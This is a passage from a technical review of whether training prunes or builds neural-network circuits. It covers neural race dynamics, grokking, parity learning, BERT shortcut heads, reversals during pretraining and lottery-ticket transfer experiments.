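The network could use its shared weights to give every trained route a dedicated path. This would fit the training examples as well as a general solution, but would be useless on untrained routes. Saxe and colleagues compared solutions with different amounts of sharing and found that the more routes pass through a path, the faster all its layers learn. They describe training as a race between paths, which the most widely shared path tends to win.

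In the example with seven domains, suppose that every strength starts at 0.01 and that $S$ and $D$ are both 1. Solving the equations shows that the shared path reaches half its target strength after about $335\tau$. A dedicated path is active in only one example in 28, and on its own it would need about $2{,}780\tau$, roughly eight times as long.

This advantage depends on how many routes are trained. With one output domain per input domain, each dedicated path receives a seventh of the examples, and the shared path learns only about twice as fast as a dedicated one. With all 49 routes trained, the shared path learns more than fourteen times as fast. In simulations with ten domains on each side, Saxe and colleagues found that shared solutions began to dominate reliably when training covered about 40 per cent of the routes.

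Once a shared solution has formed, the network can handle an untrained route without further learning. Training on any route that starts in a domain is how the network learns to convert that domain's items into a common internal code, and training on any route that ends in a domain is how it learns to convert the code into that domain's items. With seven domains and four outputs trained for each input, the simulated network answered correctly on all the untrained routes.

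Saxe and colleagues then repeated the experiment with real images. They turned MNIST digits into 10,000 tasks by combining 100 ways of scrambling the pixels with 100 ways of scrambling the labels, and turned CIFAR-10 photographs into 1,600 tasks by combining rotations with scrambled labels. On both datasets, when training covered about 40 per cent of the routes, the network performed almost as well on untrained routes as on trained ones. The CIFAR-10 result is less impressive than it seems, because the photographs first passed through part of a classifier already trained on CIFAR-10.

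Transfer also required small starting weights. Networks with large starting weights fitted the trained routes just as well but failed on the untrained ones. Their random starting connections need little change to fit the data, so training barely changes the internal code, and each input domain keeps a different one. Wentworth's tangent-space version of the hypothesis describes this regime, so the race can't explain transfer in that version.

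### What happens to the slower paths

The losing paths do not shrink, although the race otherwise seems to fit the pruning hypothesis well, since many paths compete and a few general ones win. Suppose the network contains both the shared path and a dedicated path for one of the trained routes, with every strength again starting at 0.01. By the time the shared path has learned the task, the strength of each layer in the dedicated path has risen to about 0.011. The dedicated path then contributes between one and two millionths of the answer. The error is now zero, so gradient descent stops changing either path.

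The slower path never grows because the faster one has already eliminated the error that would have strengthened it, so there is nothing to cut away. This is the weak kind of suppression from the three-path example, and it is not enough to support the removal claim.

The finished network would still look pruned, with one strong path and many weak ones that an engineer could delete without harm. Being able to prune a trained network is therefore poor evidence that training itself removed anything.

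With large starting weights, many paths would already affect the output, so training would have more to remove. But Saxe and colleagues found no transfer to untrained routes in those networks. In this model, therefore, training favours general paths when there is least to prune.

### How far the race extends beyond its model

Saxe and colleagues supplied the correct gates, even for untrained routes, so their network didn't have to learn which parts to switch on for each example. The network was otherwise linear, and the tasks were built to share a structure, because every route required the same answer for the same item. The theory explains how gradient descent finds a common solution when one exists, but it doesn't establish whether English prose and robot control have one.

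Ordinary networks have something like gates, because a unit that replaces negative results with zero switches on and off. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) asked whether training networks of such units produces the gates that allow the fastest learning. Their networks received an item and one of three contexts, and had to output the item's properties. Some properties applied in every context and others in only one.

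Jarvis and colleagues compared these networks with gated linear networks whose gates they had set by hand. The ordinary network's learning curve matched that of a gated network with four groups of units. One group was always on, and each of the others was on in two of the three contexts. No unit specialised in a single context. A gated network with a separate path for each context learned more slowly. With four and five contexts, each context-dependent group was on in all but one context, so reuse increased with the number of contexts.

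This partly addresses the worry about supplied gates, at least for a small artificial task. It also shows that reused paths need not be self-contained. Each context-dependent group produced some wrong answers, which the other groups learned to cancel, so deleting one group would disrupt the outputs in several contexts. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that their method is informative only when a few groups are enough to describe the network. When they added a second hidden layer, the learning curves varied from run to run and matched less exactly.

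Gates may also be possible in networks without built-in switches. *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* (2024) shows that, in a sufficiently wide two-layer linear network, the second layer's weights can act as gates while the first layer stores what each task requires. Ordinary training won't necessarily produce this arrangement.

The advantage of shared paths also depends on the training algorithm. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses the routing task under spectral gradient descent, a method related to the optimiser Muon. This method rescales the update to each set of weights so that all its independent directions have the same size. A weight's update is normally proportional to the number of paths through it. The rescaling removes that factor, so shared and dedicated paths learn at similar speeds. If gradient descent favours shared paths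 only because they learn faster, changing the optimiser could remove that preference.

### Pope's argument from reinforcement

In *Hypothesis*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Pope (2022) applies an informal version of the idea to ordinary networks. Pope calls a circuit general if it produces correct predictions for many training examples, whether or not it works on new ones. Each example strengthens the circuits that help with it, so a circuit that helps with two examples is reinforced twice as often as one that helps with only one, and recovers better from the damage done by training on other examples. Pope concludes that narrow circuits form first because they are easier to find, but that general circuits eventually replace them.

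The counting argument alone gives a general circuit only a modest advantage. Suppose that a network must output 1 on each of two examples. It has two narrow circuits, each active on one example, and a general circuit active on both, and their outputs add up. If the strength of each circuit is a single weight, the general circuit grows twice as fast as each narrow one and ends up providing two thirds of the answer. If the strength is the product of two weights, as in a path with two layers, growth compounds and the starting size becomes important. These are the results of gradient descent when all the weights start equal:

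| Strength of each circuit | Starting value of each weight | Final strength, general circuit | Final strength, each narrow circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Product of two weights | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Product of two weights | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

So a small advantage in reinforcement becomes overwhelming only when the path has several layers and starts weak, the same conditions as in the neural race. In all three cases the narrow circuits end up stronger than they began, so training has not removed them. If the narrow circuits had fully learned both answers before the general circuit started to grow, the error would be zero and the general circuit would receive no reinforcement. Pope's account, unlike the race, therefore needs something that weakens circuits that already work. Pope suggests interference from other examples, the randomness of SGD, and weight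 decay, which steadily shrinks every weight unless the data keep it large.

Pope offered the hypothesis as an explanation of grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer unseen ones correctly. In Rohin Shah's earlier explanation, a network that has memorised the examples moves about mostly at random until it finds the general solution, and then quickly becomes confident in it. Pope objected that the improvement was slow. In one published run, accuracy on unseen examples began to rise at about step 30,000 and levelled off at about step 800,000, so the rise took up around three quarters of training. Pope thought such a long rise fitted a gradual merging of narrow circuits into broader ones.

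Shah made several objections in the comments:

- If memorisation had already produced near-certain answers, the gradients would be close to zero and the network would hardly change. The memorising circuit must therefore have been less than fully confident.
- Small gradients would also make the switch to a general solution slow, so the long rise doesn't count against a sudden discovery.
- Pope's account predicts that randomness and weight decay help only if one assumes that they favour general circuits, and with that assumption Shah's account makes the same prediction.

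Shah conceded that his account had not predicted the result of another run, in which the error on unseen examples began to fall thousands of steps before the error on training examples did. He also thought that most networks probably combine narrow circuits into general ones, and that grokking is an exception that occurs when the task offers no intermediate steps. The two therefore disagreed mainly about grokking. If they are right about most networks, this counts against the removal claim, because merging narrow circuits constructs a new, broader one.

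Shah proposed testing his view by raising the learning rate (the size of each training step). If the network has already found the general solution when grokking starts, and only small gradients slow it down, the rest of training should speed up in proportion. Tom Lieberum tried this on modular addition, which is addition that wraps around, as on a clock. A hundredfold increase ruined accuracy, but a tenfold increase cut the grokking phase from about 1,700 steps to 150. Shah at first took this as fairly strong evidence for his view.

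Further runs gave different results. When Pope increased the learning rate tenfold after 1,000 steps, the network never reached full accuracy on unseen examples, but with a fiftyfold increase it got there sooner than usual. On a harder task with permutations of five objects, none of Lieberum's increases worked. On modular division, a learning rate five times higher worked well when used from the beginning, but destroyed the progress already made when introduced as grokking seemed to start. Shah concluded that one can't simply raise the learning rate at that point, and regarded this as evidence against his explanation. This doesn't confirm Pope's explanation, since Pope had argued that even a successful speed-up would not favour either one.

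Pope also suggested looking for circuits directly, either by measuring how many predictions each unit contributes to as training proceeds, or by deleting the most important units and counting the predictions that fail. These tests could show general circuits replacing narrow ones. Pope admitted that they would not show why, since the general circuits might replace the narrow ones for some reason other than being reinforced more often.

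### Shared gradients in language models

More recently, Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues propose in *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition* that language models generalise because many examples produce gradients in common. When the same change to the weights helps many examples, their gradients add up across a batch, so training tends towards solutions that those examples share. They report that this idea helps explain how circuits emerge in language models. The proposal is close to Pope's counting argument, but it has the advantage that researchers can measure whether the same change to the weights would help two examples without first identifying a circuit.

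Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, studied how computations are shared between positions in a sequence. A transformer uses the same weights at every position. If predicting the next word at position 20 requires a certain computation, training will build it into those weights, and the transformer will also perform it at position 5, even if it has no use there. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing. They separated its gradient from the gradients for the immediate prediction and for information that later positions look up.

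Rofin and colleagues applied the method to a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Such a transformer develops an internal record of the board, including squares that do not affect which moves are legal next. They calculated how far each part of the gradient had moved the network towards its final record of a square. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals, and higher values mean a larger contribution.

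| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate prediction | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Information for later positions | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For squares that do not affect the next move, the immediate prediction contributed nothing detectable, and circuit sharing appears to have contributed most. Rofin and colleagues also tested the role of circuit sharing by giving early and late positions separate weights in a simpler task. The network then represented a feature less well at early positions, where that feature was not yet needed.

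This is good evidence that shared weights spread computations to places where the immediate task doesn't require them. But the transformer's design uses the same weights at every position, so the result doesn't show that gradient descent would favour a shared path over a dedicated one if both were available. It also concerns only transfer between positions within one task.

In mixture-of-experts language models, each layer contains several subnetworks, called experts, and the model learns which to use for each piece of text, much as if it were setting its own gates. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining* reports that the sequences of experts chosen start out random and specific to individual examples, then become more structured and transferable between examples during training. We would expect this from the race, though the change could have other causes.

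Sharing may sometimes decide whether a path forms at all. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) describes a network that developed an internal map of the world when trained on seven tasks. A network trained on only one of these tasks, called crossing, failed to learn it, but succeeded when crossing was paired with any of the others. The paper suggests, as speculation, that the easier tasks build a coordinate system that the harder one can use. If so, pairing helped by building a shared path that training on crossing alone would not have built.

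### When the easiest path is a narrow one

Some researchers expect gradient descent to favour collections of narrow solutions. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, a post based on research from 2023, describes SGD as a greedy search that repeatedly makes the easiest available improvement and keeps it. A solution made of several shallow circuits may therefore form before a simpler one that has to be found all at once.

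The argument depends on how quickly a search gets harder as more weights have to be right together. Suppose each weight has only two possible settings. Finding two circuits of ten weights, one after the other, means searching at most $2\times2^{10}=2{,}048$ combinations. A single circuit of fifteen weights is smaller than the two together, but finding it means searching up to $2^{15}=32{,}768$. Gradient descent doesn't try combinations blindly, so these numbers exaggerate the difference, but the pair still has an advantage because the first circuit reduces the error before the second exists.

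The post tests this with images that combine a handwritten digit and a background pattern. Both match the image's label, so either is enough to classify it. The network learned to use both at comparable rates. Moving the weights in certain directions disabled one circuit but not the other, which raised the error about tenfold.

The post explains this difference by supposing that each of two circuits is certain about 90 per cent of images and guesses on the rest. If their failures are independent, both will be unsure about only 1 per cent, so the second circuit can reduce error that the first leaves. In the routing task, by contrast, the shared path eventually fits all the data, and the dedicated paths receive no further gradient. One path can rarely fit all the data in a real dataset, so many narrow paths may survive beside a general one.

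The post's second experiment fits the greedy picture less well. A network learning modular addition formed several circuits in sequence, but often two or three appeared at almost the same time, which would be unlikely if SGD found them one by one. A commenter on the LessWrong post *llms as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* argues that natural selection produced a very general learning algorithm in the human brain, whereas gradient descent tends to produce shallower circuits.

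Even in the neural race, narrow paths can win. Jarvis and colleagues give an example with four inputs of the form $(\pm1,\pm1,\pm\Delta)$. The correct answer is positive when the first two numbers differ and negative when they agree, and the third number always has the same sign as the answer. A network can use only the third number, with one path for the two positive examples and another for the two negative ones. Or it can use the first two numbers as well, with a separate path for each of the four examples.

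A path's learning speed depends on how many examples it serves and how strongly its inputs correlate with the answer. In this case, the combined signal is $\Delta/2$ for a path that serves two examples and $\sqrt{2+\Delta^2}/4$ for a path that serves one. If $\Delta$ is 0.5, the signals are 0.25 and 0.375, so the narrow paths learn faster even though a simpler, more widely shared solution is available. The shared solution is faster only when $\Delta$ exceeds $\sqrt{2/3}$, about 0.82. Jarvis and colleagues found that ordinary networks learned whichever solution was faster, even when it was the narrow one.

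## Whether training removes circuits or builds them

Pope suggested settling the argument about grokking by looking for the circuits. Researchers have since done this in several small networks by measuring particular circuits throughout training. These measurements test the removal claim directly, because a circuit that training suppresses should start strong and end weak, while one that training builds should do the opposite.

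### Memorisation and cleanup in modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. It soon answered all of those pairs correctly, but took around 10,000 passes through the training set (epochs) to generalise to the rest.

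By examining the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out the method that the network had learned. It turns each number into an angle on a circle and adds the numbers by adding the angles. For a whole number $k$, called a frequency, the number $a$ becomes the angle $2\pi ka/113$. The network combines the sines and cosines of the two angles and gives each possible answer $c$ a score proportional to

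$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

which is highest, at 1, when $c$ is correct. One frequency alone is not enough. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high still scores 0.998, because the error comes to almost exactly one full turn. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The network used five frequencies and added up their scores.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could measure the general circuit at any point in training. They removed the five frequencies from the network's output to see how well it did on the training examples without that circuit, and kept only those frequencies to see how well the circuit did alone.

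| Phase | Epochs | Training loss without the five frequencies | Loss with only the five frequencies | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The general circuit therefore forms over 8,000 epochs in which the network's results on unseen pairs hardly change. Those results improve suddenly only during cleanup, when the network removes the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the memorised algorithm as noise that hampers the general algorithm until the general one is strong enough to compete. The general circuit's steady formation is also evidence against Shah's earlier explanation, in which the network moves at random until it reaches the general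 solution.

Cleanup is the best evidence so far for the removal claim, since the network answers unseen pairs well only when it discards the memorising circuit. But the network had to build the general circuit first, and this took longer than the cleanup. Training also built the memorising circuit, in the first 1,400 epochs, whereas the removal claim concerns paths that exist from the start.

Random starting weights contain a little of every frequency, so a defender of the pruning explanation could say that training selected five of the 56 available. That is partly right, but the network can't add until its later layers combine the sines and cosines of those frequencies correctly.

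The cleanup was also incomplete. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except the general circuit's contribution from the trained network's output, the loss fell by another 70 per cent.

### Steady progress on parity

Learning parity when only a few of the bits matter looks like a better case for lucky selection. A guess at which bits matter does no better than chance if it includes one wrong bit, so a near miss and a hopeless guess have the same accuracy. Networks typically barely improve for most of training and then improve quickly. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, asked whether SGD was searching at random until it found the right bits.

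In a random search, the first guess is as likely to succeed as any later one, so some runs should finish almost immediately. Barak and colleagues found no such run in a million trials. A wider network should also finish a random search sooner, because it makes more guesses in parallel, but learning time levelled off beyond a certain width.

Their explanation is that the gradient already contains information about which bits are relevant. Take five bits, each $+1$ or $-1$, where the answer is the product of the first two. A single unit that adds all five bits with weights of 1 and replaces negative totals with zero can't compute this product. But suppose the loss is minus the output times the correct answer, averaged over all 32 inputs. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 1 then raises each relevant weight by 0.1875 and lowers each irrelevant one by 0.0625. This difference shrinks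 as the number of bits grows, so a larger problem needs more examples or more steps, but it accumulates over the steps. Barak and colleagues could see this progress in the weights while the error was still flat.

This is construction, because the units gradually come to compute something they didn't compute before. It is also a problem for Wentworth's tangent-space version of the hypothesis. Barak and colleagues prove that a network's linear approximation can't fit all parities of this kind unless the network is very wide, yet much narrower networks learned them.

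Luck in the starting weights still has some influence, as it did for Edelman and colleagues. Runs from the same starting weights took similar amounts of time even when they saw different random batches, while runs from different starting weights varied widely.

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained a network of 1,000 hidden units on 1,000 examples, each with 40 bits of which 3 mattered. The network memorised the examples first and generalised later, a pattern known as grokking. They tracked its effective size, the fewest units that still reproduced all its predictions after those with the smallest incoming weights were pruned. At the transition to generalisation, the effective size fell by orders of magnitude, and in five runs it ended at six or eight units.

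The trained network looks heavily pruned because it needs less than 1 per cent of its units, but those units were inactive while it was memorising. On average, their weights were no larger than those of a randomly chosen group until shortly before the transition, when they grew rapidly while those of the other units slowly shrank. Merrill and colleagues point out that growth alone can make a network effectively sparse, because a few large weights come to dominate the output.

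The final sizes, six or eight units, suggest that training built a particular solution to the parity of three bits. That solution uses a unit for each of the $2^3=8$ combinations, and Merrill and colleagues derived a version with six. A network of four units can also compute the parity, but training never found it. Stopping at six or eight would be odd if training worked by cutting the network down to the fewest units it needs.

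### Why weight decay favours one working circuit over another

The losing paths in the neural race never shrink, but Pope suggested weight decay as one force that could weaken circuits that already work. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation (a penalty or disturbance that discourages overfitting).

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why weight decay would favour the general circuit. (This is the same Shah who debated Pope.) Training with weight decay minimises

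$$L=L_{\text{data}}+\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $L_{\text{data}}$ measures the errors on the training examples, $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces a large output from small weights. When two circuits both fit the data, the network can lower the penalty by relying more on the efficient one.

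In a simple calculation, whether this removes the memorising circuit depends on how each circuit's output grows with its weights. Suppose that the memorising circuit needs twice the sum of squared weights that the general one needs for the same output, and that the two outputs must add up to a fixed total. If each circuit's output is proportional to a single weight, the combined sum of squared weights is smallest when the general circuit supplies two thirds of the output and the memorising circuit supplies one third. If each output is proportional to the product of two equal weights, as in a path with two layers, the squared weights grow in proportion to the output, and their sum is smallest when the general circuit supplies everything. Varma and colleagues prove for their own simplified model that either outcome can occur, depending on how output grows with the weights.

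A memorising circuit needs larger weights as the training set grows, because it has to store each new example, while a general circuit already handles new examples and doesn't need larger weights. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on enough data that nearly all the output came from the general circuit. The size of the weights needed for a given output grew with the dataset in the first group but not in the second, although results in both groups varied considerably between runs.

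There should therefore be a critical dataset size below which memorising is more efficient than generalising. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already grokked would go back to memorising if they continued training it on only a small enough part of its original training data. It did, and they called this "ungrokking". Accuracy on unseen examples fell from 100 per cent to almost zero once the remaining data were below the critical size, which was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried.

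They predicted that some runs near the critical size might settle on a mixture of the two circuits. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly did, and reached only middling accuracy on unseen examples.

Training with weight decay can remove a working circuit if another circuit fits the current data with smaller weights. On a small dataset, the circuit removed can be the general one. The pruning hypothesis depends on training tending to keep broadly useful paths, and here that happens only when there is enough data.

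The explanation is also incomplete, as Varma and colleagues acknowledge, because other researchers have observed grokking without weight decay. Grokking is slower and harder to produce in that case, and they suspect that gradient descent itself favors efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay does. They also expect the competition between circuits to be less clear-cut in realistic networks. Modular addition has a quickly learned, inefficient group of circuits and a slowly learned, efficient one with nothing in between, whereas language requires many circuits with a wide range of learning speeds and efficiencies.

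### A general ability built on shallow heads

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of work on networks' internal mechanisms, describes grokking as the controlled setting in which researchers have tracked circuits most completely. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) looked for the same kind of competition in BERT, an early pretrained language model. They fine-tuned it to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

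A model can do well on ordinary examples of this task by checking whether the two sentences share most of their words. This shortcut fails on trick examples such as "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor", which use the same words even though the first doesn't imply the second. As in grokking, the model did well on ordinary examples early in fine-tuning and improved on the trick examples much later.

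Bhaskar and colleagues searched for masks that kept the model's predictions roughly unchanged while removing many of its attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between positions in the text. Each of 12 searches removed about half of the model. All 12 subnetworks stayed within 3 percentage points of the full model's accuracy on ordinary examples, but their accuracy on one kind of trick sentence ranged from 4.1 to 50.2 per cent. Subnetworks with 70 per cent of the model removed still scored 74 to 76 per cent on ordinary examples but failed on almost all the trick ones.

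The same nine heads appeared in every subnetwork, including those that failed on the trick sentences. If the searches had chosen heads at random, the expected number shared by all 12 of the smallest subnetworks would have been less than 0.0001. The effective size needed to match the model on trick sentences also rose sharply as the model learned to handle them. If these subnetworks were rivals, as in grokking, they should instead have shared few heads, and the model's effective size should have fallen when it began to generalise.

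The nine heads were already present in the subnetworks just before the model began to generalise. Four of them link words that appear in both sentences, which the shortcut needs. When Bhaskar and colleagues removed three of the nine, accuracy on trick sentences with subject and object swapped fell from 86.7 to 3.6 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary examples fell only from 83.3 to 80.4 per cent. The heads that the model added later evidently depend on the shallow ones. Locating each noun in both sentences, for instance, helps the model detect that two nouns have changed places.

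This is strong evidence against the removal claim for this model. The shallow circuit became a component of the general one, so suppressing it would have destroyed the ability that the pruning hypothesis is supposed to explain. But the result gives some support to the candidates claim. Many of the same heads appeared when Bhaskar and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to recognise questions with the same meaning, and they suggest that these heads may have detected repeated words before any fine-tuning. If so, the heads would have come from pretraining rather than from the random starting weights.

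The main findings also held for RoBERTa and GPT-2, with some differences in GPT-2. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that much larger models, such as those with 7 billion weights or more, may generalise differently.

### Two opposite rules in one network

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, trained transformers from scratch to avoid the complication of pretraining. One task was to turn statements into questions. English uses a hierarchical rule that moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, so "My walrus who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?" A simpler, linear rule moves the first auxiliary, which gives "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?" The training questions fitted both rules, so only separate test sentences could reveal which one a network had learned.

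The transformers had 48 attention heads, and Ahuja and colleagues searched for masks that kept or removed whole heads without changing any weights. They used 100 of the test sentences to search for a subnetwork that followed the hierarchical rule. They also searched for one that fitted the training data but got the test sentences wrong, as the linear rule would.

After 15,000 training steps, the full network answered 30 per cent of the test sentences correctly. It contained a hierarchical subnetwork that answered all of them correctly and a linear subnetwork that answered none, although the linear one was perfect on sentences like those in training. The searches first found the linear subnetwork at about step 6,000 and the hierarchical one at about step 9,000, when the full network still answered only 5 per cent correctly. Both subnetworks remained for most of the 300,000 steps, even as the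 full network moved closer to the hierarchical rule.

The searches found neither subnetwork in untrained networks. This doesn't conflict with the proofs about large random networks, because those proofs rely on deleting individual weights rather than whole heads. The failure suggests that training built both subnetworks, and training did not completely suppress either one afterward.

Ahuja and colleagues suspected that the linear subnetwork survived because the training data was consistent with the linear rule. They added 10,000 examples that fitted only the hierarchical rule to the original 100,000 and trained new networks. If training worked by removal, the linear subnetwork should have appeared early and then disappeared. The search never found it, even with 128 combinations of search settings. When they instead added examples that fitted only the linear rule, the hierarchical subnetwork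 never appeared. The extra examples seem to have affected which circuits formed.

A failed search can't prove that a subnetwork is absent. In transformers with a single head per layer, the searches usually found neither subnetwork, although the full networks followed the hierarchical rule on about 70 per cent of test sentences. Those networks must have computed their answers in a way that masks over whole heads don't reveal.

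### Switching during pretraining

If training removes circuits permanently, a shallow circuit should stay gone once a general one has replaced it. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested saved copies of large language models from many points in pretraining and found repeated reversals.

One of Wen and colleagues' tests lists solved sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on, then asks for a sum whose answer breaks the sequence. A model can either continue the sequence or do the arithmetic. OLMo3-32B, an openly released model with 32 billion weights, was correct 81 per cent of the time after training on 2.17 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At 2.19 trillion it was never correct, and at 2.21 trillion it was correct 81.7 per cent of the time. They found similar swings when the examples in the prompt reversed the usual labels, when a true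 statement sounded false, and when a puzzle had a tempting wrong answer. Larger models gave the general answer more often, but they also switched back and forth on harder tasks.

Wen and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations for the swings. Scores on standard tests were stable over the same period, so the models were not getting better and worse at everything. The swings also appeared in the probabilities the models gave to right and wrong answers, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause them. One further training step barely changed the results, even with a high learning rate, and averaging the weights of five saved copies reduced the swings but did not eliminate them.

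They propose that general and shallow circuits compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training determine which prevail. In a small experiment, they continued training OLMo3-32B on data selected to favour either arithmetic or continuing the sequence, and the model settled into the favoured behaviour. With randomly chosen data, it kept switching between the two.

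Wen and colleagues measured behaviour but did not identify the competing circuits or measure their strength, so the models might have lost and rebuilt a circuit each time. It seems more likely that both circuits survived and only the balance between them changed, because the behaviour returned quickly and Ahuja's opposite subnetworks coexisted for a long time. Either way, training on trillions of tokens had not permanently removed the shallow behaviour. There was also no single switch from shallow to general behaviour, since the correlation between a model's results on two collections of film reviews was only 0.43 on the test with reversed labels.

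The reversals also affect later learning. Wen and colleagues trained two checkpoints of OLMo3-32B further on mathematics, one saved after 4.5 trillion tokens of pretraining and the other after 4.9 trillion. The earlier checkpoint then scored 36.3 per cent on a test of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8 per cent. If pretraining steadily removed narrow paths and left useful ones, the later checkpoint should have done at least as well.

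### The comparison with synaptic pruning

The pruning hypothesis is appealing partly because of an analogy with the brain. In much of the human cortex, the number of synapses, the connections between nerve cells, rises quickly early in life and falls through childhood and adolescence. Neuroscientists call this loss synaptic pruning, and activity influences which synapses survive. Muscles give a clear example. At birth, several nerve cells connect to each muscle fibre in a mammal. Over the following weeks, all but one withdraw, while the remaining connection grows.

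The nearest counterpart to synaptic pruning in a neural network is probably weight decay, because it penalizes every connection, much as every synapse in a brain uses energy and space. But engineers can turn weight decay off, and most of the evidence that it removes whole circuits comes from small networks trained on artificial tasks.

Brains and artificial networks also develop in a different order. A young brain produces a surplus of synapses, much of it without instruction from particular experiences, and then loses some. An ordinary artificial network has all its weights from the start and neither gains nor loses any. A grokking network discards a circuit that it learned from its training examples, which is more like replacing an early habit than trimming an inborn surplus. BERT needed more of its attention heads as it learned to generalise.

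Pruning explains only part of learning, even in the brain. Surviving synapses change in strength, and new ones continue to form in adulthood. Cells must grow a new synapse to restore a lost connection, whereas a weight in a neural network that has shrunk almost to zero is still part of the network, and further training can enlarge it.

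## Whether a pruned subnetwork from one task serves another

Even if training builds most of a network's circuits, the ones that survive could still help with other tasks, which is the transfer claim. The most direct test is to prune a network on one task (the source) and then train the remaining subnetwork on another (the target).

### What an experiment can carry over

A subnetwork is a mask together with a set of weights, and the weights can come from before, during or after training on the source task. Success on the target task can therefore have different causes, and each needs its own control experiment.

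- The mask may be useful with any weights. To test this, researchers give it fresh random weights and compare it with a random mask that keeps the same share of weights in every layer.
- The starting weights may be lucky. Frankle and Carbin's comparison with fresh random weights tests this.
- The trained weights may contain something the network learned on the source task. To test this, researchers keep the mask and compare the trained weights with the starting weights.

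A random mask that ignores the ticket's layer proportions is a poor control. Morcos, Paganini and colleagues (2019), in *One ticket to win them all*, point out that the first layer of VGG-19 has only 1,792 weights, so a mask that keeps 1 per cent of every layer leaves it with 18. Eighteen weights can pass on very little of a photograph. Magnitude pruning across the whole network removes mostly weights in the larger, later layers and leaves the first layer relatively intact. A ticket might beat the random mask for this reason alone, whatever paths it contains. A fairer control is to shuffle the ticket's mask within each layer, which keeps the layer proportions but destroys the paths.

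### Tickets moved between image datasets

Morcos and colleagues moved tickets between six image collections, from Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) to ImageNet and Places365 (a large set of scene photographs). They used VGG-19 and ResNet-50 and gave each ticket a new random output layer to suit the target's classes. They pruned in up to 30 rounds, after which about 0.1 per cent of the weights remained.

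On every collection, tickets from ImageNet and Places365 performed almost as well as tickets found on that collection. Tickets from smaller collections transferred less well, but size was not the only reason. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both have 50,000 training images, yet tickets from CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, consistently transferred better. VGG-19 tickets also worked with an optimiser other than the one used to find them (an optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), although some did worse than random tickets when most of the weights remained.

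The control in these experiments was weak, so the results support the transfer claim less than they seem to. The random tickets had new weights and a mask shuffled across the whole network, so they didn't keep the same proportion of weights in each layer as the winning ticket. In a separate check on CIFAR-10, Morcos and colleagues gave several masks new random weights. Shuffling the mask within each layer hurt performance somewhat, but shuffling it across layers hurt performance far more. Much of the winning tickets' lead in the transfer experiments could therefore have come from their layer proportions.

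The tickets' starting weights were also already partly trained. Morcos and colleagues rewound them to the end of the first epoch for the smaller datasets and the third for ImageNet and Places365. With batches of 512 images, one epoch of CIFAR-10 is about 100 steps, while three epochs of ImageNet is over 5,800. This longer head start may partly explain why tickets from large datasets transferred better. It can't explain the advantage of CIFAR-100 over CIFAR-10, since the starting weights for both had been trained for the same number of steps.

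Mehta (2019), in *Sparse Transfer Learning via Winning Lottery Tickets*, pruned a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and transferred the resulting subnetworks to Fashion-MNIST and to SmallNORB, a set of photographs of toys. A subnetwork that kept its trained weights matched the full pretrained network with 6.9 per cent of the network's weights on Fashion-MNIST and 5.5 per cent on SmallNORB. When Mehta reset the same subnetworks to their original starting weights, none of any size matched the full pretrained network.

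So the trained weights carried a benefit that the mask and starting weights did not. The mask may still be useful, because Mehta compared an untrained subnetwork with a network already trained on CIFAR-10. Morcos and colleagues compared tickets with other tickets, which is an easier standard. The two studies also got different results for VGG-19, whose tickets did not transfer well in Mehta's experiments even with trained weights. Mehta's only source dataset was CIFAR-10, which was also a relatively poor source in the experiments by Morcos and colleagues.

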